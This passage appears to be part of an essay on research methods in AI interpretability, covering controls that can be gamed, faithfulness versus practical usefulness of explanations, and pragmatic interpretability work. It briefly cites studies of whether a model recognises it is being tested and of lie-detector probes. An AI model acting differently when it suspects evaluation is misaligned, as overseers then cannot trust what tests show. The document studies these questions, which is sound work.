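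A rule could also slow down exploratory work. Someone looking inside a new model may not yet know what needs explaining, let alone what the competing explanations are. Chamberlin wanted facts before interpretations, and Platt accepted surveys and systematic measurements as long as they led to tests. Applying the rule only to claims about mechanisms would leave room for such work. Olsson and colleagues, for example, published a largely exploratory study and rated their evidence for large models as medium and correlational. Mayo would still ask exploratory researchers for some check that could expose an artefact. Most of the tests in the table would be a small addition to the original work, though training a second SAE for a large commercial model would be expensive.

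The hardest objection to answer is that a control loses its value once people aim to pass it. McCann kept the 0.99 threshold but switched to a prediction method that could hardly fail. Von Klinski and colleagues chose their new probe's training data to break the same associations they then tested. Lin and Liu concede that disclosure sections could become boilerplate.

Researchers can say which tests their method passes by construction, as McCann did. A stronger safeguard is to let someone else choose the control after the claim is fixed. A critic who wants the claim to fail is more likely to pick a test that would expose a flaw, which Mayo calls a severe test. Involving a critic takes time and requires someone willing, so it makes most sense for claims that others plan to build on.

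### Usefulness instead of faithfulness

Doubts about causal scrubbing led Shlegeris to propose judging explanations by what they let researchers do, such as construct inputs that fool the model or detect which of two mechanisms it is using. Researchers could apply this test even if nobody knows whether a score of 35% is good. They would still use faithfulness scores to search for explanations, but would judge the project by the practical task, much as developers train language models to predict text and then judge them by the quality of their answers.

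Google DeepMind's interpretability team has since moved in this direction. Its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a shift from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where the team can measure progress on proxy tasks. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) cites work at Anthropic on whether a Claude model recognises that it is being tested, in which simple activation steering worked better than complex methods.

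Practical tasks have exposed weaknesses that internal scores did not show. SAEs had impressive labels and explained much of the variance in activations, but simple baselines beat them at steering. One commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected that the most important breakthroughs rarely have a foreseeable use. That is a fair warning against judging all research by practical tasks, though the post only calls for more pragmatic work than there is now.

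A more serious problem is that a wrong explanation can still be useful. ROME edits facts well, but its success doesn't confirm where the model stored them. Several lie detectors seemed to work until von Klinski and colleagues separated truth from obedience. Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers must specify exactly what a method measures to know when success on a proxy task will carry over to new conditions. A useful explanation can therefore replace a faithful one only when future inputs will resemble the test.

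The two standards are most alike when the rivals predict different results on the practical task. Shlegeris's example of finding inputs that fool the model is such a task, since models with different mechanisms should fail on different inputs. In 2026 Anthropic researchers judged explanations of behaviour in a related way, by whether they help predict how the model's responses change when someone edits the prompt. Changing the doctor to a woman would quickly distinguish Lee and colleagues' two readings of the translation neuron. But two internal mechanisms can respond to every edit in the same way, so anyone who wants to know which heads or layers to change must also test predictions about the effects of changing them.
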